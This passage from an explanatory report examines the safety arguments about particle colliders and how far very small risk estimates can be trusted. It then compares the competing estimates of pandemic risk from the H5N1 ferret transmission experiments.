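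After Kent's criticism, the committee withdrew its reassuring descriptions, accepted that every bound based on observation could fail under unfavorable assumptions, and relied on theory instead. Kent considered this an adequate scientific response, but he was more troubled by how Brookhaven handled the change. As he understood it, the US government had approved the experiments partly because of the original report. He knew of no attempt to seek approval again or to tell the press that the argument had changed, and in April 2003 the laboratory's website still directed readers to the first version.

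The committee may well have been right to rely on theory. But Brookhaven had wrongly presented the bounds to the public as sufficient on their own. Although the verdict was the same, the public deserved to hear that the case for safety now depended on trusting the theory.

### Correcting for our own survival

The Moon and the supernovae are evidence that doesn't depend on our having survived, but neither is evidence about vacuum decay. Nobody can see a bubble of new vacuum coming, because it travels as fast as the light that would reveal it, so the only evidence against such bubbles is that we are still here. Anyone who accepts the selection effect will therefore be less reassured by the huge number of past collisions.

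Tegmark and Bostrom tried to close this gap. For strangelets and black holes, they could point to planets and very old stars that still exist and whose destruction would not have killed us. In the revised version of their paper, they use their argument from the Earth's late formation only for vacuum decay. Kent's objection to the argument does not apply in that case, because the decay would destroy a region of space whether or not its planets had formed yet. They thank Kent among those who spotted loopholes in the first version.

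They were 99.9% confident that the rate of natural catastrophes was at most one per billion years. To get a bound for colliders, they used the Brookhaven report's claim that nature would trigger such disasters at least a thousand times as often as an accelerator would. Dividing one in a billion by a thousand gave a yearly risk below one in a trillion (10⁻¹²), which they called "reassuringly small".

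The factor of a thousand is the weak step. In *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, Kent replied that on cautious assumptions the Brookhaven analysis supports a factor of only ten. That would raise the bound to one in ten billion a year, and the limit on expected loss over ten years from 0.06 lives to six. For vacuum decay, a factor of a thousand is far too low, because Hut and Rees's count shows that natural collisions outnumber artificial ones by much more than that. For strangelets, the comparison between natural and artificial collisions was doubtful from the start, and correcting for our own survival doesn't make it more reliable.

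### The changing case on black holes

In 1999 physicists said that no foreseeable collider could make a black hole. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017), a legal scholar's study of how courts should treat such disputes, two teams of theorists showed in 2001 that the LHC could make one under certain assumptions. In their theories, space has extra dimensions that are too small to notice, and gravity becomes much stronger at very short distances.

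CERN acknowledged that the question needed more work. A group it had set up reported in 2003 that any black holes would be harmless because they would evaporate almost at once through Hawking radiation, which Stephen Hawking had predicted in the 1970s. But no experiment had detected this radiation, and in 2004 a pioneer of the theory cast doubt on it. CERN's 2008 review still expected black holes to decay before they reached the detector walls, so Johnson overstates the change in writing that CERN stopped relying on Hawking radiation after this. CERN did, however, also begin to ask what would happen if black holes did not decay.

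Giddings and Mangano (2008) gave three arguments that particle colliders were safe, each assuming that the previous one fails, in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*.

The physicists first gave a more general reason than Hawking's calculation to expect a black hole made in a collider to decay. In quantum mechanics, a particle that can decay does so unless a conservation law forbids it. No such law would stop a black hole made from the quarks inside protons from turning back into ordinary particles, and it should last only about 10⁻²⁷ seconds.

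Even if black holes were stable, most would carry an electric charge, because they would form from charged quarks. Matter slows charged objects in ways that physicists understand well, so the Earth and the Sun would stop charged black holes, even those that cosmic rays had created moving at enormous speed. Ellis and colleagues note that billions would have accumulated inside both bodies by now, with no visible effect. This argument would not apply to black holes that lost their charge, but the process that would remove it works on much the same principles as Hawking radiation, so it is hard to see how a black hole could lose its charge without also evaporating.

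Giddings and Mangano nevertheless assumed that black holes could be both stable and neutral. The growth rate of such a black hole would depend on the distance at which gravity changes from its stronger, extra-dimensional form to its ordinary one. If that distance is less than about 200 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the size of an atom), a black hole inside the Earth would not grow significantly during the solar system's natural lifetime.

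If the distance is greater, black holes could grow dangerously fast. For this case, Giddings and Mangano used evidence from white dwarfs and neutron stars, dead stars so dense that they would stop even a fast, neutral black hole. If colliders could make stable black holes of this kind, cosmic rays would have made them in these stars too, and the stars would have been destroyed long ago. But astronomers know of such stars that are at least a billion years old, which rules out these black holes for any distance above about 15 ångströms. Since growth is too slow to matter below 200 ångströms, the two arguments together cover every possible distance, and both apply between 15 and 200.

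The calculation uses pessimistic assumptions throughout. It assumes the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest possible in the stars. It also assumes that the most energetic cosmic rays are mainly heavy nuclei, despite growing evidence that they are protons. Our own survival doesn't bias the calculation, because it relies on stars that we could see disappear.

### CERN's 2008 review

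Ellis and colleagues built their black-hole chapter on this work. They also updated the safety argument about strangelets, which had a real weakness. The LHC would collide lead nuclei at about 30 times RHIC's energy, and cosmic rays that energetic are much rarer. Dar and colleagues had warned in 1999 that their margin of safety would be about 53,000 times smaller for the LHC, and they advised finding better arguments. Applying that factor to their main figure weakens the bound on the risk to about one in a thousand over ten years.

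By 2008, physicists had measurements from RHIC itself. The mix of particles coming out of its collisions fitted a simple model that depends only on the temperature and the surplus of matter over antimatter. As the collision energy rises, that surplus falls and strangelets become harder to make, so the LHC should make fewer of them than RHIC did, if they exist at all. The measurements are better evidence than the fact that RHIC had not destroyed the world, because they test the theory behind the original argument.

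The review also considered magnetic monopoles, hypothetical particles with only one magnetic pole, which in some theories break up protons. According to an earlier calculation, a monopole would destroy about a microgram of matter before leaving the Earth. Ellis and his colleagues concluded that nothing the LHC might make posed a threat.

Critics had reasons to be uneasy about the process. Johnson says that all five reviewers came from CERN's Theory Division, although the review's title page places one of them, Igor Tkachev, at a Moscow institute. Mangano sat on the review, which relied on a paper he had written with Giddings, and Giddings was expecting a visiting post at CERN when he worked on that paper. The astrophysicist Rainer Plaga argued that Giddings and Mangano had not ruled out the danger, and they replied to only some of his points shortly before the LHC started up. In 2010 Ellis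 told *Physics World* that such reviews were a "foregone conclusion" with no scientific motivation, because the answer always came back to cosmic rays.

That remark understates the work physicists did. The simple version of the cosmic-ray argument did not cover slow, neutral black holes, and physicists needed a long calculation about white dwarfs and neutron stars to extend it to them. Working for CERN also did not always give people a motive to call colliders safe. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) points out that a delay to RHIC, Brookhaven's collider, could have benefited CERN, yet Dar's group, writing from CERN, concluded that RHIC was safe.

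### Does the case hold up?

Johnson sees the sequence of confident verdicts, new discoveries and replacement arguments as possible evidence that the physicists started from the answer they wanted. The pattern is a fair reason for suspicion, and it would be damning if each new argument had been weaker than the last or had merely avoided the latest objection. But the argument had become harder to refute by 2008, when Giddings and Mangano granted the critics' main premise, that Hawking radiation might not happen, and still found no danger.

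Anyone who thinks the LHC could destroy the Earth with a black hole must now believe that space has suitable extra dimensions, that black holes break a basic rule of quantum mechanics by never decaying, that they lose their charge anyway, and that a pessimistic calculation about dense stars is badly wrong. A strangelet disaster would require all five of Kent's conditions, and some reason why neither the astronomical evidence nor RHIC's measurements rule it out. The arguments against these disasters are not fully independent. Kent notes that the bounds from observation also rest on theory, and one deep error might undermine several arguments at once. Even so, the conclusion that colliders are safe is very well supported.

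The early public case for collider safety was much worse than the physics. Brookhaven's committee treated weak bounds on the risk as strong ones, and physicists ruled out black holes in future colliders by relying on a theory of gravity that soon had serious rivals. Kent suggested that one team make the case for safety and another look for flaws in it, a practice he understood to be common in the study of large disasters. He took the second role himself and found a possibility that both earlier groups had dismissed. A positively charged strangelet would be harmless in the wall of a laboratory, but in the Sun, where gravity forces nuclei together, it might start a runaway reaction. Someone would first have to send it there, perhaps in a spacecraft built with reused detector parts. Kent thought the risk very small, but he still wanted laboratories to be careful with any material that might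 contain strangelets.

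## How far can a very small probability estimate be trusted?

Dar and his colleagues calculated that the chance of disaster at RHIC was below one in fifty million, and Kent then found several ways in which their argument could fail. Ord and colleagues at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute generalized this worry. Any calculated chance of disaster assumes that the calculation, and everything behind it, is sound. When the calculated chance is tiny, the argument may be far more likely to be flawed than the disaster is to happen, and most of the real risk may then come from the possibility of a flaw.

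### How one in a billion becomes one in a million

Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A mean that the argument for safety is sound. P(X|A) is the probability of the catastrophe given that the argument is sound, and this is the only figure that the argument can supply. The total probability must also cover the case in which the argument is unsound:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

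This follows from the axioms of probability, so any dispute has to be about the numbers that go into it.

Suppose a team of scientists puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Their argument looks very solid, and a reader sees only a one in a thousand chance that it contains a serious flaw. The reader thinks the catastrophe would be unlikely even then, and again settles on one in a thousand. The total is

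P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶,

or just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the scientists' figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. The same applies to a claim that something cannot happen at all. When Bethe called the ignition of the atmosphere "simply impossible", he was in effect setting P(X|A) to zero, which leaves the second term exactly as it was.

For most risks the correction isn't worth making. It might raise a risk from 10% to 10.001%, which makes no practical difference, but the same addition would double a risk of one in 100,000. The correction also matters more when the stakes are higher. An extra one in a million chance of a house fire isn't worth investigating, but an extra one in a million chance of a billion deaths is an expected loss of a thousand lives.

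Ord and colleagues argue that practically any doubt about a risk estimate of one in a billion should push it up, because the figure has almost no room to fall. The essayist Scott Alexander (2010), in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, gives a deeper reason. He imagines an election model that gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. If the model has a bad enough bug, its output is worthless, and we are back to what we would have believed without it, perhaps 50%. An argument we trust at 99% can therefore lower a probability by a factor of about a hundred at most, however small the number it produces, because there is a 1% chance that it should not have changed our estimate at all.

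### Errors of theory, model and calculation

Risk analysts usually separate doubts about a model from doubts about the numbers they feed into it. Ord and colleagues thought this too crude, because it leaves out both arithmetic mistakes and failures of the underlying science. They split an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. To estimate the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth, for example, astronomers start from a theory of gravity, use it to build a model of particular bodies with measured positions and speeds, and then calculate the paths. The theory only has to be adequate for the job, so Newton's will often do even though it isn't strictly correct. The chance that the argument is sound is then

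P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C),

where T means that the theory is adequate, M that the model is adequate and C that the calculations are correct. The second factor depends on the theory because a bad theory tends to produce bad models. An arithmetic slip is equally likely either way.

Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth shows how a theory can fail. In the nineteenth century, he used the Earth's temperature and the conduction of heat to calculate that the planet was between 20 and 40 million years old, less than a hundredth of its actual age. He left out the heat from radioactive decay, which nobody had yet discovered. The omission was a gap in the physics of his day, though it would count as a mistake in the model if someone made it now.

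In *These are not the probabilities you are looking for*, a post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog shortly before the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) was launched, Toby Ord pointed out that physicists already knew their theories were incomplete, because relativity and quantum mechanics don't fit together. They were building the LHC to find out more. That incompleteness is a good reason to distrust calculations of what happens inside a collision. It is a weaker objection to the argument that the collisions are safe because dense stars have survived similar ones caused by cosmic rays, although that argument needs some theory as well.

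A model can fail even when its designers understand the theory. Before the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test of 1 March 1954, some of the best physicists in the world, working on a problem they knew to be dangerous, predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. The actual yield was 15 megatons. Ronald Bailey explains in Reason's *A 1-in-1,000 Chance of Gotterdammerung* that the designers had missed a reaction in lithium-7, which breaks up when fast neutrons strike it, producing tritium, a fusion fuel, and boosting the supply of neutrons. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

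Calculation errors can be much more mundane. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because software from the contractor Lockheed Martin used Imperial units where NASA's software required metric ones. Programmers used a standard Java search routine for nine years before anyone noticed that it failed on very large lists.

### How often are arguments wrong?

Nobody has reliable statistics on mistakes in risk assessments, so Ord and colleagues borrowed figures from other fields. In a large database of biomedical research, journals had retracted about one paper in 16,000. A statistical model suggested that the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if all journals' papers were scrutinized as closely as those in the top journals. Ord and colleagues treat this estimate as a lower limit on the rate of serious flaws, since many flawed papers are never retracted.

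"Probing the Improbable" uses hospital data to estimate how often people make arithmetic errors. A wrong dose can kill, so hospital staff have every reason to be careful. The median study found errors in about 5% of the drugs that staff gave, and 15 to 40% of those errors concerned the dose, so about 1 to 2% of doses were wrong. Risk analysts are probably better at arithmetic and have more time to check it, but probably not by many orders of magnitude, so the paper treats one mistake per thousand simple calculations as a reasonable estimate. The supernova argument by Dar's group takes around 30 steps. Even if the chance of an error at each step were only one in 10,000, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, which is 150,000 times the risk that the argument was meant to establish.

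These rates don't apply directly to physics. Biomedical papers rely on noisy data from living things, and a nurse with a drug chart has less time to catch mistakes than a theorist whose colleagues check the result for months. Ord and colleagues accept that error rates may be lower in the hard sciences. A bigger difficulty is that most errors are harmless. One survey found that roughly 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* were flawed, but largely through rounding and copying mistakes. *Probing the Improbable* itself calls the lost spacecraft the "Mars Climate Observer" and describes the break-up of lithium-7 as a decay, and neither slip affects its conclusions. We need the rate of errors serious enough to overturn a verdict of safety, and neither the retractions nor the dosing studies measure it.

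The record of risk assessment is more relevant, and it isn't reassuring. RHIC had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom tried to correct its safety case for the observation selection effect, and their correction also had a weak step. Even the reported figures are inconsistent. The bound that Brookhaven's committee first called comfortable is about one in 10,000 in Kent's account and one in 5,000 in *The Black Hole Case*. Outside physics, *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) describes two estimates of the chance that laboratory work on influenza would cause a pandemic. Both used the same simple model but they differed by more than seven orders of magnitude, so at least one must be wrong by a factor of more than 3,000.

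### The formula applied to the Large Hadron Collider

For the LHC, Ord and colleagues ran the argument backwards. They asked what someone would have to believe for the machine to be acceptable. A disaster would kill the 6.5 billion people then alive. If society would accept an expected loss of at most 1,000 lives, the probability of disaster must not exceed 1,000 / 6,500,000,000, or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. They then granted, for the sake of argument, that the safety case had only a one in 10,000 chance of being seriously flawed. This gives

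P(X|not A) ≤ (1.5 × 10⁻⁷) / 10⁻⁴ = 0.0015, or 0.15%.

Anyone who wants to switch on the LHC must therefore believe that, even if the safety case is wrong, the chance that the collider destroys the Earth is below about one in 650. With a limit of one expected death, that chance would have to be below one in 650,000. Both figures leave out future generations, and counting them would make the requirement stricter.

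"Probing the Improbable" calls it "overly bold" to assume a value below 0.15% without a substantive argument. It concludes that CERN's safety report should not be the final word, and asks for more work by a group with expertise beyond theoretical physics.

### How likely is disaster if the argument is wrong?

But P(X|not A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, may itself be minute, since a mistake in the argument does not make a machine dangerous. The total is very sensitive to this value. In the one in a billion example, changing it from one in a thousand to one in a million brings the total down from one in a million to two in a billion, only double the scientists' own figure. Ord and colleagues answer that we have very little idea what value to use. That is true, but it gives no more reason to choose a high value than a low one.

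Bailey's headline in Reason confused the chance of a flaw with the chance of a disaster. A correction at the end of the article gives Ord's estimate of the chance of disaster from switching on the LHC as between one in a million and one in 10,000, an expected loss of between 6,500 and 650,000 lives. If the chance of a flaw is one in 1,000, Ord's estimate implies a 0.1% to 10% chance that the world would end if there were a flaw.

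This seems too high because it uses A in two senses. If A is the argument of a single paper, a failure rate of one in 1,000 is plausible, but a reader who learns that the paper is wrong still has all the other arguments for safety, so P(X|not A) stays very small. If A is the whole case for safety, its failure would leave the reader with much less reason to expect safety, but the whole case is also much less likely to fail than one paper. Combining the failure rate of a single paper with the ignorance that would follow if the whole case failed counts the same doubt twice. Johnson writes that the upper limit on the LHC's risk depends mostly on the chance that its safety assessment is flawed. That is right for an upper limit, but the risk is that high only if a flaw makes disaster certain.

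In *When (Not) to Use Probabilities*, on Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, objected to the numbers in the conference talk that first presented the argument. He would have accepted the argument without numbers, that the papers might be wrong and, if they are, the LHC might be dangerous. But the speaker had given each step a probability of at least one in 1,000, and Yudkowsky thought these figures had no basis and made shaky reasoning seem authoritative. He also found it disingenuous to suggest that a bit more analysis could settle the matter, since no physics paper can rule out an error in the analysis. He would rather debate the general rule of banning experiments unless the arguments for their safety are absolutely certain.

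The complaint about invented numbers is fair for the one in a million example, but it applies less to the LHC calculation, which starts from a limit and works out how confident one would need to be. No paper can remove the doubt, but a good one can reduce it, which is enough if the remaining risk becomes small compared with the stakes. Yudkowsky acknowledged a puzzle in his own position. He would be far more alarmed by a lottery machine with a known one in a million chance of destroying the world than by the LHC, yet he didn't believe he could make a million statements as safe as "The Large Hadron Collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only about once.

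### Pencils, lotteries and the argument's own flaws

CERN's Michelangelo Mangano heard the talk in Oxford in July 2008 and was furious. "I can apply that estimate of a 1-in-1,000 chance to everything," he said, according to Reason. By the same reasoning, it seems, nobody should drop a pencil, because nobody can prove that doing so won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world. Not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, so the expected losses cancel out.

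This is a good answer for pencils, and it distinguishes them from strangelets, for which physicists can at least describe a mechanism. But it depends heavily on how plausible the mechanism is, and physicists have to judge that using the same theories that the argument gives us reason to doubt.

The argument also applies to itself, as its authors admit. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that readers should take a reported one in a billion at face value. If there is a 10% chance that the right figure is one in a million, the overall probability is

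0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 10⁻⁷,

which is still a hundred times the reported figure. The reply works against doubts about the method in general. It doesn't help if the one in a million is itself too high because someone guessed badly at P(X|not A).

We confidently give a lottery ticket a one in a billion chance of winning without adding anything for the possibility of error. On Alexander's account, this is because someone who knows only that Bob is one of a billion players already gives him a one in a billion chance. If the draw turns out to be rigged, there is no more reason to think it is rigged for Bob than for anyone else, so allowing for that error doesn't raise or lower the estimate. The tiny probability of a collider disaster is different because it comes from an argument, and without that argument we might have started with a much higher estimate.

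### What lowers the doubt

A second argument helps most when it would still hold if the first failed. If two arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and their flaws are independent, the chance that both fail is one in a million. Ord and colleagues praise Giddings and Mangano's case on black holes for layering its arguments in this way. In practice, though, arguments usually share something, such as an assumption. If that assumption has a one in 10,000 chance of being false, the chance that both arguments fail is at least one in 10,000. Adding more arguments that rely on the same assumption doesn't lower that minimum.

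Kent argues that to show a risk is below some figure, we must be as confident in every hypothesis behind the estimate as that figure requires. Ordinary research doesn't train people for this. Scientists routinely ignore ideas that have a 1% chance of being right, because they would get little done otherwise, but when the Earth is at stake, even a one in a million chance of error is "alarmingly high".

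Independent replication is good at catching errors in arithmetic and code but less good at catching a faulty model. A second team that checked the Castle Bravo calculation with the same incomplete list of reactions would have got the same wrong yield, so a team replicating an estimate needs to build its own model from the start.

Sometimes a theory of large disasters also predicts smaller ones, and analysts can compare those predictions with the record. Beard and colleagues describe studies that assume a fixed mathematical relationship between the size of an event and its frequency, fit it to past bioterrorism or solar flares, and use it to estimate the chance of something much worse. Even if the fit looks good, the estimate can mislead if the largest events have different causes or if conditions have changed. Near misses add information where accidents are scarce. If asteroids of a certain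 size had a 0.4% chance of hitting the Earth each year, a century of records would probably contain no impacts but might well contain several close passes. These methods help little with strangelets, because there is no small version of a strangelet disaster.

People who expect a certain answer tend to find it, whether they are defending an experiment or protesting against it. To counter this, Ord and colleagues recommend splitting the work between two teams. A "blue" team assesses the risk objectively, a "red" team tries to show that the danger is real, and the two criticise each other over several rounds, revising their models and estimates. Kent, for example, acted as a one-man red team on the supernova argument. He noticed that a dangerous strangelet might become harmless by absorbing hydrogen, the main gas between the stars, but grow by absorbing the heavier nuclei found on Earth, in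 which case the supernova record could not be used to judge the danger to Earth.

A red team must be free to discuss the flaws it finds. In a comment under his post for the Oxford Uehiro Centre, Ord complained that CERN seemed to have asked its scientists not to discuss the LHC's safety, when it should have asked them to attack the analysis. Ord and colleagues believe that methods like red teaming could often cut the chance of error by several orders of magnitude. They cite no trial that measured such an effect, and a red team trained in the same physics may overlook a reaction that everyone else has missed.

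## How have biologists and governments judged research that could start a pandemic?

A microbe can multiply after it escapes, so an accident in one laboratory could in principle harm people everywhere. Biologists first had to judge this kind of danger in the early 1970s, when they learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Forty years later, virologists made a deadly bird flu spread between ferrets. Critics' and defenders' estimates of the risk from that work differed by a factor of tens of millions.

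### Asilomar

In 1971 Paul Berg was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other biologists warned him that the bacteria might spread the DNA from person to person, and he put the experiment off. By 1973 the technique had become easy enough for many laboratories to try similar experiments.

In July 1974, Berg's committee asked scientists to pause experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would insert DNA from animal viruses. The pause was voluntary, and as far as anyone knows, laboratories kept to it.

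In February 1975 about 140 people, nearly all scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should follow. They had almost no data on the hazard, so they agreed to match containment to their best estimate of the hazard. Work with DNA from bacteria that already swap genes in nature would need little more than good laboratory practice, while work with DNA from animal viruses would need much stricter precautions. They also decided that nobody should yet do the most dangerous experiments, such as those with highly pathogenic organisms.

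Physical containment relied on barriers such as safety cabinets and filtered air. The biologist Sydney Brenner also pressed for biological containment, which meant using bacteria weakened so that they could not survive outside the laboratory. This would still protect people if somebody spilled a flask or broke a rule.

In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into rules for the research it funded. Specialists in infectious disease concluded in 1977 that the standard laboratory strain of the gut bacterium could not easily become an epidemic germ. Two years later, NIH scientists reported that a mouse tumour virus was far less infectious when bacteria carried its DNA than in its natural form. NIH relaxed the rules in stages.

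This record is good in several ways. The scientists acted before anyone was hurt, began with strict rules, and tied each precaution to a hazard that later experiments could measure. The rules also lasted. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) describes them as the basis of biosafety for much of today's research and proposes replacing them with a policy covering all biohazards. The public can comment until 19 October 2026.

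Critics fault the organisers for deliberately leaving biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. The organisers did so partly because time was short and accidents seemed more urgent. But the Soviet Union was then building up a secret biological weapons programme that used genetic engineering, despite having signed the treaty against such weapons that came into force a month after the meeting. The public also had little say. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the pause, and in 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, set up its own citizens' review.

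Asilomar is also weaker evidence of self-restraint than its reputation suggests. The pause lasted seven months, and the people who ended it wanted to get back to work. Because the danger turned out to be small, nobody learned whether they would have given up a promising line of research if the evidence had kept pointing to a serious danger.

### The bird flu experiments

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely passes between people, but by 2011 it had killed about 60% of those with confirmed infections. That year two teams, led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin, reported modified forms that spread through the air between ferrets, which often stand in for humans in flu studies. The teams wanted to know whether the virus could acquire this ability in nature. The experiments were dual-use research, because the same results could help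 health officials watch for a pandemic or help someone start one.

The first dispute was over publication. In December 2011 an official advisory panel, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, asked the teams to leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. The following March, after seeing revised manuscripts, it supported publishing both papers in full, though its members were divided over Fouchier's. Both appeared in 2012.

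Board members had partly been reacting to a misunderstanding. Fouchier had called his virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", but he toned down his description of the virus after the board had judged the danger. Michael Imperiale, a board member, later said the original paper had led members to believe that the virus was lethal when it spread through the air, and had not made clear that it spread less readily than seasonal flu.

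Scientists also disagreed about the value of the work. Casadevall, Howard and Imperiale (2014), in *Reply to "Can limited scientific value of potential pandemic pathogen experiments"*, argued that the experiments gave unequivocal evidence that H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals, and that this evidence would help people prepare. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby replied that governments should have been preparing anyway, and some already were. In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014), they wrote that they could see no effect of the experiments on H5N1 policy. They also thought the experiments should be compared with other uses of the same money, such as safer flu research or better surveillance.

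In October 2014, after a run of accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. It asked researchers with existing funding to pause voluntarily. The pause affected 18 of more than 250 NIH projects on these viruses. Lipsitch and Inglesby supported the pause and did their own numerical risk assessment to show that one was possible.

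### Two thousand deaths a year, or one escape in 33 billion years

The calculation by Lipsitch and Inglesby multiplies three quantities.

- **Infections.** Between 2004 and 2010, American laboratories handling "select agents", a government list of dangerous germs and toxins, reported four infections at biosafety level 3, the second-highest of four containment levels. The laboratories had accumulated 2,044 years of work between them, which gives about 0.2% per laboratory-year.
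- **Spread.** Simple models put the chance that one infected worker starts a global outbreak at 5% to 60%. The chance of a pandemic is then roughly 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year.
- **Deaths.** Past flu pandemics infected 24% to 38% of humanity. With seven billion people and a death rate among the infected of between 1% and 60%, a pandemic would kill about 20 million to 1.6 billion people.

The expected loss is therefore between 2,000 deaths (0.0001 × 20 million) and 1.6 million deaths (0.001 × 1.6 billion) for each year that one laboratory does this work. The article first gave the low estimate of a pandemic's death toll as two million instead of 20 million. *Erratum for Lipsitch and Inglesby, Moratorium on Research* (2015) corrected the error two months later.

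They said their figures might be too high because most of this work takes place in laboratories with extra protection, and because a virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people. The figures might also be too low, because the 2,044 years include laboratories at other containment levels, so the true rate at level 3 must be higher than 0.2%.

Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), used the same American reports but reached a very different estimate for his own laboratory. None of the four infections involved a virus, so he took the rate of viral infection to be below one in 70,000 per person with access per year. He then lowered that rate to account for each safeguard in his Rotterdam laboratory. For a laboratory with ten workers, he estimated less than one infection that spread to other people in 33 billion years.

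The two estimates of the yearly chance of spread from one laboratory differ by a factor of about 40 million.

| Fouchier's change | Lowers the risk by a factor of | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Counts fewer than one viral infection instead of four infections of any kind | 4 | US reports |
| Assumes ten workers instead of the average 34 people with access | 3.4 | US reports |
| Sealed cabinets, training, working in pairs | 10 | Assumption |
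| Vaccination of staff | 3 | Studies of the general population |
| Antiviral drugs after exposure | 5 | Studies of treatment |
| Infected staff shed less virus | 100 | Assumption, informed by studies |
| Quarantine after exposure | 100 | One contact or none, instead of about 100 |
| Virus adapted to ferrets spreads less well in people | 2 | Ferret experiments and judgement |

Three of the changes, by round factors of 10, 100 and 100, together account for a factor of 100,000, and the other five for about 400. The dispute is therefore mostly about how well the safeguards in one building work, which nobody had measured.

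The disagreement hardly depends on the death toll. Fouchier thought 60% mortality unrealistic but offered no alternative figure. Even if a pandemic killed 1.6 billion people, his highest estimate of its probability would imply only about 0.05 expected deaths a year.

### Which estimate is more believable?

*Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2015) disputes almost every row of that table. Its best statistical point is about the first row. If no viral infections are seen in a given number of laboratory-years, the usual 95% upper limit on the rate is three divided by that number, not one divided by it. The same rule gave 0.3% for a coin that landed tails a thousand times. Even with all 2,044 laboratory-years, the limit is about 0.15% per laboratory-year, close to the 0.2% that Fouchier was trying to replace. The correct limit would be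 higher, since many of those years were spent on bacteria.

American reports also leave out viral infections caught in laboratories abroad. Workers in Singapore, Taiwan and China caught SARS in laboratories in 2003 and 2004, and in Beijing the virus spread to other people and killed one of them.

Counting people with access also makes the work look safer, because some of them may rarely enter the laboratory. From 1982 to 2003, an institute within NIH recorded three infections in 634,500 hours of work at level 3, or about one per 106 full-time years. The select-agent reports give one per 17,500 years of access, a rate about 165 times lower. Fouchier preferred these reports because they were newer and biosafety had improved. That improvement might explain some of the gap, but surely not all of it.

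More fundamentally, the safeguards can fail together, because drugs and quarantine help only if someone notices the exposure. Lipsitch and Inglesby cite a review that found most laboratory infections had no identifiable cause. If one infection in ten goes unnoticed, and each unnoticed infection has a 5% chance of spreading widely (the lowest of the original estimates), then the average chance of spread across all infections is at least 0.5%, however well quarantine works in the other nine cases. That is more than 150 times Fouchier's highest figure.

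Critics cited three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2014 to show how germs get past safeguards. In each, staff sent material out of a high-containment laboratory because they wrongly believed it was harmless or did not contain a dangerous flu virus. Sealed cabinets in the laboratory that sent the material could not protect people in the one that received it. Fouchier replied that none of the incidents had infected anybody, but the staff were lucky, and the incidents still show how safeguards can fail.

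In *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time"* (2015), Fouchier agreed with another critic, Lynn Klotz, that the factor of ten needed further analysis, that vaccines are not readily available for some bird flu viruses, and that biosafety measures can't stop someone from deliberately removing a virus. But he rejected Klotz's assumption that 30 laboratories were involved, saying that only slightly more than a handful had done such work and that all had rigorous safety practices.

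His figure of 33 billion years isn't credible as an estimate of the total risk. If there is even a one in 1,000 chance that his adjustments are badly wrong and the critics' lowest figure, 0.01% a year, is right, then the risk is at least one in ten million a year, over 3,000 times his highest estimate. Ord and colleagues used the same reasoning about colliders, and it is stronger here because we know that laboratory workers get infected.

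The critics' range may still be wrong for Fouchier's work, because it describes an average laboratory working with a virus that spreads among people as pandemic flu does, and Fouchier had reasons to think that neither his laboratory nor his virus fit that description. Lipsitch and Inglesby consider the possibility that only one ferret-adapted strain in four is dangerous to humans, which would cut their risk estimate to a quarter. They add that the benefits would shrink even more, because three of every four alarms would be false if health officials used the ferret results to pick out threatening viruses. Fouchier maintained that researchers can learn about airborne transmission in general from ferrets without being able to predict what a particular virus will do in people. That is a reasonable defence of basic research, but it weakens the claim that officials can use the experiments to identify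 which wild viruses are dangerous.

Fouchier also compared the laboratory risk with the natural one. Flu pandemics have occurred about every 30 years, a chance of roughly 3% a year, and he thought the next one was orders of magnitude more likely to come from nature than from a laboratory. Ten laboratories would add between 0.1% and 1% a year at the critics' rates, so nature is the more likely source even on their figures, though not always by orders of magnitude. The laboratory risk adds to the natural one, so the comparison justifies the experiments only if they reduce the natural risk enough to offset it.

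Both sides could call their figures evidence-based because both used real records, but each had to decide which laboratories were similar enough to count. The critics chose a broad group with a known number of infections, while Fouchier chose one laboratory with unusual protections. That laboratory had no infections to count, so he had to judge the effect of each protection separately. For a decision about funding research in many places, I would put more weight on the broad group than on the assurances of one well-run laboratory.

 

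### What data would narrow the gap?

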